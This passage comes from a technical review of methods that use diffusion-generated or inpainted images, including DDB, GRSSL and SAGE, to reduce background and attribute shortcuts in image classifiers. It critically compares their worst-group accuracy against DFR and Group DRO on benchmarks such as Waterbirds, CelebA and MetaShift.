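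The 99.9% comparison therefore supports using generated images most clearly when no balanced real images are available. The standard Waterbirds validation set contains 133 real images of waterbirds on land, and refitting the last layer on them might well do better than 84.2%.

### Group DRO after synthetic pretraining

On the 99.9% versions, Basu and colleagues also trained a network on Clustered DreamBooth images and then fine-tuned it on the real images with Group DRO. Its WGA was 81.8% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, 58.3 and 37.2 points above Group DRO alone. The simpler second step of refitting only the last layer, without balancing the groups, had given 84.2% and 81.8%, which are 2.4 and 17.4 points higher than with Group DRO as the second step.

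A likely reason is that fine-tuning the whole network lets it memorize the few real minority images and relearn the shortcut, while refitting only the last layer leaves the features unchanged. Basu and colleagues tested this combination only on the 99.9% versions, not on standard Waterbirds or CelebA. Group DRO is strong on those standard datasets, so results there would show whether generated images add anything to it.

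### The FFR rerun and mixed training sets

FFR also pretrains on generated images but then fine-tunes the whole network. In Basu and colleagues' rerun, its WGA was 69.5% on Waterbirds, 68.9% on CelebA and 67.4% on UTKFace, which is 14 to 22 points below Group DRO's on the standard datasets. It beat the listed ERM scores on Waterbirds and CelebA but not on UTKFace. The procedure that uses plain Stable Diffusion images and refits the last layer scored 2.4 points higher than FFR on average but 5.4 points lower on UTKFace.

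The rerun probably understates what FFR can do. For each dataset and bias ratio, Qraitem and colleagues chose a learning rate and whether to freeze the batch-normalization layers, which rescale a network's features during training. Basu and colleagues note that FFR relies on extensive tuning but do not describe the settings of their rerun. In that rerun, on CelebA at a bias ratio of 99.9%, FFR's WGA was 22.8% and its average accuracy was 47.7%, worse than random guessing between two classes. In Qraitem and colleagues' own tests, on different tasks, FFR's accuracy stayed stable up to the same ratio. The rerun does show that FFR can fail badly when its second step is not well tuned.

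The results from mixing real and generated images support Qraitem and colleagues' main argument more directly. Basu and colleagues used Clustered DreamBooth images in each case and compared their two-step procedure with two ways of training on both kinds of image at once:

| Training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real images plus balanced generated ones | 77.9 | 48.3 | 74.8 |
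| Real and generated images, balanced in total | 79.1 | 46.7 | 70.4 |
| Generated images first, then a last-layer refit on real ones | 88.1 | 84.1 | 76.0 |

On CelebA, mixing left WGA at about the level of ERM. The remaining imbalance may explain the result in the first row. Adding 3,750 generated images to each group reduces the imbalance, but women still make up 84% of the blond people.

That explanation does not apply to the second row, where the groups are the same size. Subsampling, which balances the groups using only real images, reached 85.6%, while the balanced mixture reached 46.7%. This suggests that equal group sizes do not help much when one group is mostly generated images and the others are not. The result fits the shortcut that Qraitem and colleagues describe, although differences in tuning could also contribute.

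### The failure on UTKFace

Generation was least reliable on UTKFace. At the standard ratio, only Clustered DreamBooth beat ERM, by 1.7 points, and DreamBooth was 16.4 points below ERM. Basu and colleagues found that DreamBooth's pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and demographic groups, while Clustered DreamBooth's were more varied.

At 99.9% imbalance, the order reversed. Worst-group accuracy was 67.8% with plain Stable Diffusion and 60.5% with Clustered DreamBooth, the lowest of the four generators. Girls were the worst group with Clustered DreamBooth. When Basu and colleagues inspected the images of girls it had generated, they found grayscale images, images unlike the dataset and some images of boys.

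The pictures of boys are more damaging than a waterbird on the wrong background. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the generator has to change the spurious attribute and keep the class. On UTKFace, the class is gender, and Basu and colleagues generated girls with models trained on boys, and men with models trained on women. The generator therefore has to change the class, and whenever it fails, the classifier trains on a mislabeled image. They could have generated girls with the model trained on women, changing the age and keeping the gender, but they report no such test.

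Using the contrastive loss in both training steps raised Clustered DreamBooth's WGA on the heavily skewed UTKFace from 49.6% to 60.5%. On Waterbirds at 99.9%, the loss added only 0.9 points, so it accounts for little of the lead over Group DRO there. The standard deviations printed for LoRA and DreamBooth on UTKFace are identical at both ratios, which suggests a copying error, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between those two generators is due to chance.

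## Editing objects and backgrounds by inpainting

A generator that draws a whole image can get the class, the background or the style of the dataset wrong. Inpainting regenerates only part of a real photograph and leaves the rest almost unchanged. *DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) uses it to repaint the object and keep the background, so that a waterbird on a lake becomes a landbird on the same lake. Yadav and colleagues instead keep the bird and repaint the background. Both studies report about the same worst-group accuracy as DFR on Waterbirds and a lead of 8 to 9 points on the MetaShift shelf test. That lead is barely larger than sampling error, and methods without a generator achieve much of it.

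### How DDB repaints the object

DDB, short for diffusion-driven balancing, starts from a network trained with ERM:

1. Learn a new word, or token, for each class by textual inversion, as ASPIRE does, until a prompt such as "A photo of a [token] bird" makes Stable Diffusion reproduce a few example images of the class.
2. From each class, select the training images on which the ERM network has the lowest loss. Most of them should be majority images.
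3. Find the object in each image with LangSAM, a model that takes a text prompt such as "animal" and returns a mask of the matching region.
4. Repaint the masked region with Stable Diffusion, using the token of the *other* class.
5. Discard edits that fail two tests based on the ERM network's predictions.
6. Continue training the ERM network on the real and generated images, with extra weight on the generated ones.

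Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, z_0. If the mask M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the starting point for step 4 is

z_t = (1 − M) z_0 + M (√ᾱ_t z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε),

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls towards zero as the noise level t rises. The object dissolves into noise while the background stays intact, and the generator then turns the noise into an object of the new class.

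Yazdan Parast and colleagues learned each token from 20 to 40 minority images, taken either from the validation set with group labels or from training images with a high loss. They used minority images because masks often cover too much, according to the supplement to *DDB* (2025). On CelebA, the mask should cover only the hair but sometimes includes the face. A token learned from women without blond hair then produces a woman's face, so the edited image still belongs to the intended minority group.

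Selecting images by low loss worked well for landbirds, where 1,292 of the 1,300 selected images had land backgrounds. For waterbirds, it selected every image in the class, including all 56 with land backgrounds. On CelebA, it could not separate women from men among people without blond hair, since the two groups are about equally common. Of the 12,000 images selected, 5,125 showed women, and editing these to show blond hair adds to the majority group of blond women. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues instead fixed the number of generated images for each minority group, worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 85.6% to 87.1%.

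### How DDB discards failed edits

The two tests in step 5 both check whether the edit changed the ERM network's predictions. One requires the network's probability for the old class to fall below its average for training images of that class. If LangSAM fails to find the bird, the picture hardly changes and usually fails this test.

The other test uses integrated gradients, a way of dividing a change in a network's output among the pixels responsible. For an original image x, an edited image x′ and the network's score f for the new class, pixel k receives

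IG_k = (x′_k − x_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x + α(x′ − x)) / ∂x_k dα.

DDB sums these values inside the mask and keeps the image if the total exceeds a threshold. This should remove images whose prediction changed for a reason other than the new object.

Integrated gradients summed over the whole image equal f(x′) − f(x), the rise in the network's score for the new class. Unchanged pixels contribute nothing because x′_k − x_k is zero, so if inpainting left everything outside the mask exactly as it was, the sum inside the mask would equal that rise. If a network relies on the background, its score may barely rise even when the new bird is well painted, so the test can discard images that would be especially useful for correcting the network.

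Pruning removed 924 of the 2,412 edited Waterbirds images. On MetaShift, it removed 299 of the 400 dog photographs edited to show cats, often because the dog was tiny or missing, but only 134 of the 400 cat photographs edited to show dogs.

### DDB compared with DFR

The table gives WGA for DDB with and without pruning, alongside the baselines that Yazdan Parast and colleagues list.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
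|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6 | 42.2 | 67.0 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| DDB without pruning | 91.3 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| DDB | 93.0 | 85.8 | 81.2 |

DDB leads DFR by 0.1 points on Waterbirds, which amounts to less than one of the 642 test photographs in a waterbird group. On CelebA, it trails DFR by 2.5 points, or four to five photographs of blond men. Neither difference is evidence that one method is better. DFR has the advantage of fitting its last layer to real validation images. DDB also takes much longer. Generating and checking its images took about an hour for Waterbirds and five hours for CelebA on an A100, a fast data-center processor.

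Pruning appears to help on all three datasets, by 1.7, 4.1 and 0.6 points. Sampling error could explain each difference if the runs are compared as independent samples. The small effect on MetaShift is surprising, since more than half of the edited images used there without pruning had failed the tests.

A later method from the same group suggests that generating images is unnecessary on the two larger datasets. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) freezes the ERM network and takes the feature vectors of a small, class-balanced set of training images. It then adjusts these vectors so that a final layer trained on them makes smaller errors on the hardest validation images. Its WGA was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, 0.1 and 3.4 points above DDB's, and it took less than three minutes on either dataset once the ERM network was trained. Like DFR, it learns from the validation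 images, but it does not use their group labels in training.

HSFM also works on images that Stable Diffusion cannot edit well. Each image in the Dominoes dataset shows a small picture of a car or truck above a handwritten digit. DDB's edits of these low-resolution images often failed to turn a car into a truck or a truck into a car.

### How much DDB's score depends on its settings

Yazdan Parast and colleagues varied the number of images used to learn each token on Waterbirds:

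| Images used to learn the token | WGA | Edited images discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no token) | 88.9 | 1,018 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 818 |
| 20 | 89.9 | 804 |
| 30 | 93.0 | 737 |
| 40 | 90.3 | 782 |

WGA does not rise steadily with the number of images. With a learned token, it ranges from 89.9% to 93.0%, and the published score is the highest in the table. The four scores with a token average 90.9%, two points below DFR.

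The reported standard deviation for the 93.0% is 0.1 points, but it comes from three runs that repeated only the final training phase. It does not include variation from learning the token again or generating new images. The variation in the table suggests that repeating these steps could change the score by considerably more than 0.1 points.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose the share of images to edit and the loss weights by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for those images. They set the pruning threshold from a sample of generated images. The validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, so the standard error at 90% accuracy is about 2.6 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a setting that gives 90% from one that gives 93%.

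The loss weights matter because they make DDB a form of reweighting as well as generation. The training loss is

L = L_train + γ₁ L_gen1 + γ₂ L_gen2,

where L_train is the average loss on the real images in a batch and the other two terms are the average losses on the generated images of each class. On Waterbirds, the chosen weights were γ₁ = 6 and γ₂ = 10. Generated images therefore carry 16/17, or 94%, of the total weight in a batch that contains both classes of them, however few they are. The figure is 90% on CelebA and 83% on MetaShift.

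Almost all the generated birds belong to minority groups. DDB gives minority groups about nine-tenths of the total weight on Waterbirds, whereas balanced sampling would give them half. A network trained on this loss for long enough could learn the opposite shortcut, predicting landbird from a water background. The very low learning rate of 0.000005 probably helps prevent this. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report no run that puts the same weight on the real minority images, so it is unclear how much of the gain over ERM comes from the new birds and how much from the weighting.

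### Repainting the background and learning to ignore it

Yadav and colleagues, who call their method GRSSL in their tables, argue that adding edited images to the training set does not force a network to ignore the background. They therefore add a training stage for that purpose:

1. Find the object with Grounding DINO, which draws a box around whatever a text prompt names, and trace its outline with the Segment Anything Model.
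2. Repaint everything else with FLUX.1-Fill, a newer inpainting model, once for each of four prompts. The Waterbirds prompts describe an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest.
3. Paste the original object back over the result with a softened edge, and keep the image if Grounding DINO can still find the object.
4. Train the network to give similar features to the same object on different backgrounds.
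5. Fine-tune it to predict the class, with equal group weights for two epochs and Group DRO for another four.

Step 4 is contrastive learning. Each batch contains pairs of images of the same object on two different backgrounds. If z_m is the network's output for image m, z_p is the output for its partner and sim is their cosine similarity, the loss for image m is

−log [ exp(sim(z_m, z_p) / τ) / Σ_{n≠m} exp(sim(z_m, z_n) / τ) ],

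with τ = 0.2. The sum covers every other image in the batch, including the partner. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 with the partner and 0.5 with each of ten other images. The loss is then 0.86. If the new background made the partner look no more similar than the others, the loss would be log 11, or 2.40. The network can lower the loss by representing what the two pictures share, which is the bird. This stage uses no class labels.

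One advantage of repainting the background instead of the object is that a failed edit usually leaves the class label correct. If DDB fails to turn a waterbird into a landbird and pruning doesn't remove the image, the classifier trains on a mislabeled bird. GRSSL keeps the original bird, so the worst likely outcome is an incorrect background label.

GRSSL's other advantage is that the background does not predict the class among its generated images, because it places every bird on two water and two land backgrounds. In DDB's generated images, nearly all the birds on water are landbirds, and nearly all those on land are waterbirds. A network that treats real and generated images differently, the shortcut Qraitem and colleagues describe, could therefore still predict a bird's class from the background. By Yadav and colleagues' counts, GRSSL raises the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to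 2,204 and lowers the bias ratio of the whole training set to 59%.

GRSSL is suited only to shortcuts in the background, so it could not correct the link between gender and hair color in CelebA. Yadav and colleagues did not test it on that dataset.

### GRSSL's results and the rerun of DDB

Yadav and colleagues tested GRSSL on Waterbirds, MetaShift and a subset of NICO++ containing foxes and wolves. The subset's training images show both animals on grass, outdoors, on rock and in water, and its test images show them in autumn or dim light. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA). *Decompose-and-Compose* (DaC; Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) cuts real photographs apart and recombines the pieces without a generator.

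| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| DFR | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| DaC | 92.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| DDB, rerun | 88.4 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| GRSSL | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

GRSSL and DFR differ clearly only on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, GRSSL leads by 0.2 points, or about one more photograph classified correctly. On NICO++, it leads by 0.1 points, while the standard deviation over three runs is almost 4 points for both methods. The smallest NICO++ test group, foxes in dim light, has 113 images, so one more correct answer there would raise that group's accuracy by 0.9 points.

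In an ablation on Waterbirds, Yadav and colleagues skipped the contrastive stage (step 4) and applied Group DRO directly to the repainted images. WGA was 89.6%, below the 91.6% listed for Group DRO on real images alone. The 2.0-point difference is within sampling error, and they do not report how they tuned the baseline, which they may have trained differently. Still, the result gives no sign that the roughly 19,000 new images of birds on varied backgrounds helped Group DRO.

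Adding the contrastive stage raised WGA by 2.9 points, to 92.5%. Two other training choices had larger effects. Removing the two epochs of equal group weights lowered WGA to 87.7%, and using the same learning rate for every layer, instead of lower rates for the early ones, lowered it to 85.8%. Yadav and colleagues did not try these two settings with Group DRO on real images, though Group DRO might also have benefited from them.

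When Yadav and colleagues reran DDB, it scored 4.6 points below the published result on Waterbirds and 3.0 points below it on MetaShift. The Waterbirds difference is larger than sampling error would explain. The spread over three runs was also much wider, at 1.8 points instead of 0.1. Yadav and colleagues do not describe the rerun's settings, so poor tuning is one possible cause. Another is ordinary variation in the tokens and generated images, which the published spread does not include. The rerun score of 88.4% is close to the 88.9% that DDB's developers measured without a learned token.

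If the rerun is representative, DDB is 3.9 points worse than DFR on Waterbirds and no better than DaC on MetaShift. GRSSL's scores come from its developers, and no one else appears to have tested it.

### Why the gains are largest on MetaShift

In MetaShift's training set, cats and dogs never share a context, so the context predicts the class perfectly.

Reweighting cannot change that, because there are no exceptions to upweight. In *Discover and Cure*, upweighting scored 60.5% on the shelf test, slightly below ERM's 62.1%, and Group DRO scored 66.0%.

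Inpainting can fill in the missing combinations of animal and setting. DDB paints dogs on sofas and cats beside bikes. GRSSL places cats in parks and on streets, and dogs in bedrooms and living rooms. Neither method's prompts mention a shelf. The edited images help because the training settings no longer distinguish cats from dogs, so the animal itself becomes the reliable cue.

The comparison with NICO++ supports this explanation. Its test contexts are new, as in MetaShift, but its training set already contains many exceptions to the link between animal and context. Both animals occur in all four training contexts, and a classifier that used only the context would be right on 63% of the training images. GRSSL's lead over DFR is 8.9 points on MetaShift and 0.1 on NICO++, though the test sets are too small for this difference to be more than suggestive.

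Roder and Schweighofer (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. They trained each method on Waterbirds twice, once with all the training images and once without the 240 minority images. Without those images, WGA fell from 90.7% to 15.1% for DFR and from 82.2% to 27.6% for Group DRO. Their own method, AutoBackSwap, cuts out each bird and pastes it onto the background of another training image. It beat DFR by more than 2 points with the minority images and reached 92.2% without them.

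DFR's collapse suggests that it had no minority images for refitting the last layer either. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that features learned without minority images can still be good enough when balanced validation images are available. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of editing images when neither the training data nor the refitting data contains real minority images.

The generator may not be essential to AutoBackSwap, which uses it only to fill the hole that the bird leaves in its old background. Roder and Schweighofer found that scrambled pixels or no filling at all could work nearly as well. Waterbirds may be unusually favorable to this method because its images are themselves collages of birds and backgrounds.

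Cutting and pasting also works on MetaShift, which consists of ordinary photographs. DaC uses the ERM network's attention to separate the animal from its background, pastes it onto the background of an image from the other class and fills any gaps with a flat color. It then retrains only the last layer. Its WGA of 78.3% is 5.5 points above DFR's, about two-thirds of DDB's published gain. In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast and colleagues attribute the strong MetaShift results of DDB and DaC to augmentation, which makes them less dependent on the small validation set than DFR is.

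### What the small MetaShift sets can show

DFR is also at a disadvantage on MetaShift because it refits its last layer on validation images, and there are only 34 cats and 47 dogs. Balancing them would leave 68 images, compared with 532 on Waterbirds, to fit a layer with 2,048 input features. This shortage may explain some of the lead that DDB and GRSSL have over DFR.

The DFR baseline also comes from a single source. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues measured the 72.8% by refitting their own ERM network, and the later papers list the same score. That network had a WGA of 61.3%, compared with 67.0% for the one DDB started from. No one reports DFR's score on the stronger network.

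DDB leads DFR by 8.4 points, and GRSSL leads it by 8.9. With 201 test cats, sampling error could explain a difference of up to about 8.2 points between two independent samples at the accuracies of DDB and DFR. This threshold is probably too strict because all methods are tested on the same photographs, so the improvement over DFR is likely to be real. However, DDB's true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 16 points. DDB and GRSSL lead Group DRO by about 15 points, which is clearly more than sampling error would explain. Their leads over DaC, 2.9 and 3.4 points, could be due to sampling error, as could the difference between the two methods, since GRSSL classified only one more cat correctly than DDB.

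Average accuracy gives a different picture of the gain:

| Method | Worst class | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 66.0 | 73.6 | 7.6 |
| DFR | 72.8 | 77.5 | 4.7 |
| HSFM | 77.2 | 77.4 | 0.2 |
| DaC | 78.3 | 79.3 | 1.0 |
| DDB, published | 81.2 | 81.3 | 0.1 |
| GRSSL | 81.7 | 82.6 | 0.9 |

DDB's WGA is 8.4 points higher than DFR's, but its average accuracy is only 3.8 points higher. The rest of the WGA lead comes from more even accuracy on cats and dogs. HSFM achieves this without generated images, with a WGA 4.4 points higher than DFR's and almost identical average accuracy. Moving DFR's decision threshold until it is equally accurate on both classes might have a similar effect.

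DDB's loss weights for generated images directly affect this balance. They differ by class, at 1 and 4 on MetaShift, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose them by WGA on the validation set. The validation images show shelves, so the test context influenced the choice of weights even if it did not appear in training. The choice was also noisy, because one more correct answer among 34 cats changes their accuracy by 2.9 points. DDB's almost equal accuracy on the two classes in the test set is partly luck, because for a classifier equally good on both, the difference between the measured accuracies would have a standard error of about 3.7 points.

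GRSSL's score is less exposed to this problem because Yadav and colleagues used the same training settings on all three datasets, except for the width of one layer used only in the contrastive stage.

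## Generating without group labels: SAGE

DDB uses group information to choose its settings, and GRSSL uses it to write its prompts. SAGE (subpopulation-aware generative enhancement) uses no group labels on training or validation images. Luo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on the MetaShift shelf test. On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from refitting the last layer on a few hundred generated images, and much less comes from the thousands of images that SAGE adds to the training set.

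### How SAGE decides what to generate

Without group labels, no method can guarantee a good worst-group accuracy. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) gives the reason: unless a classifier is perfect, someone could define a group that contains only its mistakes, and its accuracy on that group would be zero. Every method of this kind therefore needs an assumption about what the groups look like. SAGE assumes that images with the same shortcut look alike to a pretrained vision model and will end up in the same cluster. It has five steps:

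1. Convert each training image to a feature vector with CLIP and cluster the images of each class separately. The clustering algorithm, affinity propagation, picks a number of typical images and assigns every other image to one of them. It does not need the number of clusters in advance.
2. Create a new token for each cluster and fine-tune Stable Diffusion with LoRA on captions of the form "a photo of [class], [token]". The token comes to represent whatever the images in the cluster have in common.
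3. Merge clusters of the same class if their tokens have become very similar.
4. Generate as many images as the training set contains, mostly from the small clusters, and train a ResNet-50 with ERM on the real and generated images together.
5. Generate a second, much smaller set with the same number of images from each merged cluster. Freeze the network and refit its last layer on this set, as DFR does with real validation images.

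Step 4 uses inverse-density sampling. If token t belongs to merged cluster G, the probability of generating an image with t is

P(t) = (1 / |G|) × N(G)⁻¹ / Σ_G′ N(G′)⁻¹,

where |G| is the number of tokens in the merged cluster, N(G) is its number of training images, and the sum covers the merged clusters of all classes. With three merged clusters of 25, 100 and 500 images, for example, 77% of the generated images would come from the smallest cluster, 19% from the middle one and 4% from the largest.

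The merging in step 3 prevents this rule from favoring common images that the algorithm split up. Without merging, 100 similar images split into four clusters of 25 would have a combined weight of 4/25, which is 16 times the 1/100 they would have as one cluster.

CelebA is too large for affinity propagation, which compares every pair of images, so Luo and colleagues ran it on 10,000 varied images and assigned each remaining image to the nearest typical image.

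### Do the clusters match the groups?

Luo and colleagues checked the clusters afterwards against the true group labels. They measured purity, the share of images whose background or gender is the most common one in their cluster. Purity was 93.7% on Waterbirds, 98.2% on CelebA and 72.5% on MetaShift.

The baseline for these figures is the purity of a single cluster per class, which is about 86% on Waterbirds, 58% on CelebA and 63% on MetaShift. On CelebA, the clusters separate men from women very well overall, but they may not isolate blond men. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the images, so purity could be above 98% even if every one of them were in a cluster made up mostly of women.

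The purity check also included the validation images, which SAGE itself does not use. On Waterbirds, adding them raises the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to 189, which makes the group easier to find. Luo and colleagues do give some direct evidence that SAGE finds minority images with the training set alone. They show two clusters of 25 training images each in which the background conflicts with the type of bird. If one of these clusters contains only waterbirds on land, it covers nearly half of that group's training images.

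Small clusters can also reflect differences unrelated to the shortcut, such as pose or lighting, and SAGE generates more images of those too. Having the same number of images per cluster doesn't guarantee groups, or even classes, of equal size. For example, the sizes of the refitting sets imply 39 merged clusters on Waterbirds. If 30 of those were clusters of landbirds, 77% of the refitting images would show landbirds.

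### SAGE compared with other methods

The table gives the WGA figures listed by Luo and colleagues, with methods sorted by their access to group labels. DISC, the method introduced in *Discover and Cure*, looks for concepts that a network relies on inconsistently and changes the training images to weaken those concepts' influence.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
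| ERM | none | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| DISC | none | 88.7 | – | 73.5 |
| SAGE | none | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| JTT | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 64.6 |
| CnC | validation | 88.5 | 88.8 | – |
| DaC | validation | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| DFR | validation, for refitting | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 89.9 | 88.9 | – |

SAGE scores highest among the listed methods without group labels on all three datasets, leading by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. Sampling error between two independent samples could produce a lead about as large as the one on CelebA, and could easily produce the other two. SAGE trails DFR by 3.4 points on Waterbirds, slightly more than sampling error would explain, and by 2.6 on CelebA, a difference of about five photographs of blond men.

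The table leaves out several methods that also use no group labels:

- *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) introduces uLA. It trains a simple classifier on features learned without class labels and treats that classifier's predictions as a stand-in for the spurious attribute. A second network then learns to correct for them.
- *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) introduces EVaLS. It refits the last layer on held-out real images, taking equal numbers with the highest and the lowest loss in each class. The high-loss images are more often minority images.
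- *NeuronTune* (2025) looks for features that tend to be more active on misclassified images of a class than on correctly classified ones. It sets these features to zero and refits the last layer on class-balanced data.
- LaBonte and colleagues refit the last layer on half the validation set, balancing only the classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| uLA | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| EVaLS | 88.4 | 85.3 |
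| NeuronTune | 92.2 | 83.1 |
| Class-balanced refitting | 92.6 | 73.7 |
| SAGE | 89.5 | 85.7 |

On CelebA, uLA and EVaLS are within a point of SAGE, so SAGE's 7.7-point lead over MaskTune does not show that generated images are needed to reach this accuracy. On Waterbirds, NeuronTune and class-balanced refitting are about 3 points ahead of SAGE.

However, all four methods use real validation images, though without their group labels, and SAGE uses none. This difference matters most on Waterbirds, where the validation set has balanced backgrounds. When *NeuronTune* used only training images, its worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA, far below SAGE's. CelebA's validation set is as skewed as its training set, and there SAGE beats class-balanced refitting by 12 points. A generator can therefore be useful when no balanced real images are available and the groups are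 unknown.

### Separating the added images from the refitting

SAGE uses generated images twice, and Luo and colleagues tested each use separately. They also tried adding the same number of generic images, generated with the prompt "a photo of [class label]" by Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on real images | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
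| ERM with generic images added | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| ERM with SAGE's images added | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| ERM on real images, last layer refitted on generated ones | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Full SAGE | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

Refitting alone provides 15.4 of the 16.3 points that SAGE gains over ERM on Waterbirds, and 38.0 of the 41.1 points on CelebA. Also adding generated images to the training set raises WGA by another 0.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.1 on CelebA, both within sampling error. For CelebA, that meant generating 162,770 more images, compared with 564 in the refitting set.

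Each refitting score is the best from three set sizes. If the average were used instead, the added images would account for 3.3 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on CelebA, still far less than refitting. The split is less clear on MetaShift, where refitting provides 9.2 of the 14.9 points with the best size but only 4.0 with the average.

Without last-layer refitting, SAGE's images help ERM about as much as the generated images in earlier experiments, and the 4.3-point gain on Waterbirds equals ASPIRE's. Luo and colleagues compare full SAGE, which includes refitting, with ASPIRE plus ERM, and SAGE leads by 10.8 points on Waterbirds and 35.2 on CelebA. Without refitting, SAGE trails by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA, so its lead comes from refitting rather than from better training images.

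Even the gains from the added images are uncertain. Luo and colleagues ran this ablation with a single random seed, and ERM's standard deviation over three runs was 4.2 points on Waterbirds and 3.3 on MetaShift. The ablation's ERM scores also match the three-run averages in the main results to the decimal, so the ablation may compare single runs with averages. The effects of the generic images, which range from −2.7 to +1.4 points, are uncertain for the same reasons. They show no sign of a benefit, which is consistent with the results for the untargeted Azizi images in ASPIRE's experiments.

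The added images help less than one would expect, given that half of the training set is generated and the sampling strongly favors small clusters. One possible explanation is that many small clusters may not be minority groups. Luo and colleagues do not report how many of the generated birds appear on the unusual background. Another possible explanation is the shortcut that Qraitem and colleagues describe in training sets that mix real and generated images. Basu and colleagues also got similar scores from mixing, even though they knew the groups.

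The refitting step avoids this shortcut because all the images in the refitting set are generated.

### Why refitting on generated images works

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested refitting on real data by varying the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, both in the training set and in the set used for refitting. Refitting gave significant gains over ERM only when the refitting set was better balanced than the training set, so new images were not enough on their own. The resulting WGA was close to that of an ERM network trained on data with the same ratio throughout.

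If generated images behave the same way, SAGE's refitting set must be much better balanced than the original training data. This is stronger evidence that the clusters on Waterbirds and CelebA capture the relevant groups than the purity figures are.

The gain on MetaShift needs a different explanation. SAGE combines each token only with the class it came from, so unlike DDB's, its prompts never contain a combination missing from the training set, such as a cat beside a bike. Much of the gain comes from more even accuracy across the two classes. Average accuracy rose from 77.4% to 82.3%, while the gap between average and worst-class accuracy fell from 13.2 points to 3.2. The rest could come from greater variety within the clusters, which match the backgrounds only loosely on this dataset.

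### Can generated images replace a balanced validation set?

Luo and colleagues also refitted the same ERM networks on real validation images with equal numbers from each group. The table gives the resulting WGA, with the number of images in parentheses.

| Refitting set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, balanced | 89.7 (532) | 62.8 (728) | 69.5 (68) |
| Generated, small | 84.1 (312) | 80.2 (376) | 62.6 (44) |
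| Generated, medium | 88.6 (468) | 82.6 (564) | 68.5 (88) |
| Generated, large | 85.9 (624) | 79.5 (752) | 73.4 (132) |

On CelebA, generated images appear to give worst-group accuracy almost 20 points higher than real ones do. Luo and colleagues say this is because their clusters balance finer differences than the four labeled groups do, and because the real set depends on which majority images are sampled. They acknowledge that standard DFR reduces the sampling problem with an ℓ1 penalty and by averaging several fits, and that they used neither.

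Those omissions are unlikely to explain a score of 62.8%. Other researchers have refitted the last layer on real images in several ways that depart from standard DFR, and all of them did better on CelebA:

| Refitting on real images | CelebA |
|---|---|
| Standard DFR | 88.3 |
| Fixed ℓ2 penalty, no averaging over subsets | 87.0 |
| No penalty | 86.0 |
| One fit instead of ten | 85 |
| Training images instead of validation images | 80.7 |
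| Features from a network never trained on CelebA | 73.1 |
| Luo and colleagues' version | 62.8 |

The 87.0% comes from LaBonte and colleagues, who sampled the groups equally during training instead of averaging over balanced subsets. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the other five comparison scores. Leaving out either the penalty or the averaging lowered their scores by only 2 to 3 points. Omitting both could lower them by more than the two drops combined, but LaBonte and colleagues' result suggests that a simple replacement for the penalty prevents a large drop.

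A weak starting network is also an unlikely cause. Luo and colleagues' ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 44.6%, and Kirichenko and colleagues raised four networks that started between 40.6% and 46.9% to between 85.6% and 88.3%. The cause may be the training settings for the last layer, because Luo and colleagues used the same settings for real and generated images, and settings that suit one may not suit the other.

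Compared with a properly working DFR, the best generated set is 2 to 6 points worse on CelebA, not 20 points better. The test set has 180 images of blond men, so sampling error could explain the 2 to 6 point gap. The results suggest that generated images can provide most of the benefit of a labeled validation set, but they don't support the claim that finer balancing makes generated images better than real ones.

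On Waterbirds, the best generated set scores 1.1 points below Luo and colleagues' own DFR result and 4.3 points below the published DFR result. On MetaShift, 88 generated images did about as well as 68 real ones, and 132 did 3.9 points better. Generation has an advantage here because it can supply more images than the small validation set contains, though a 3.9-point difference is within sampling error.

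Luo and colleagues did not test whether refitting needs the generator, which they could have done by refitting the last layer on equal numbers of real training images from the same clusters. The closest results suggest that real images might do nearly as well. Kirichenko and colleagues' refit on balanced training images, which used the true group labels, reached 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 88.6% and 82.6% for SAGE's generated set. EVaLS, which picks real held-out images by their loss, reached 88.4% and 85.3%.

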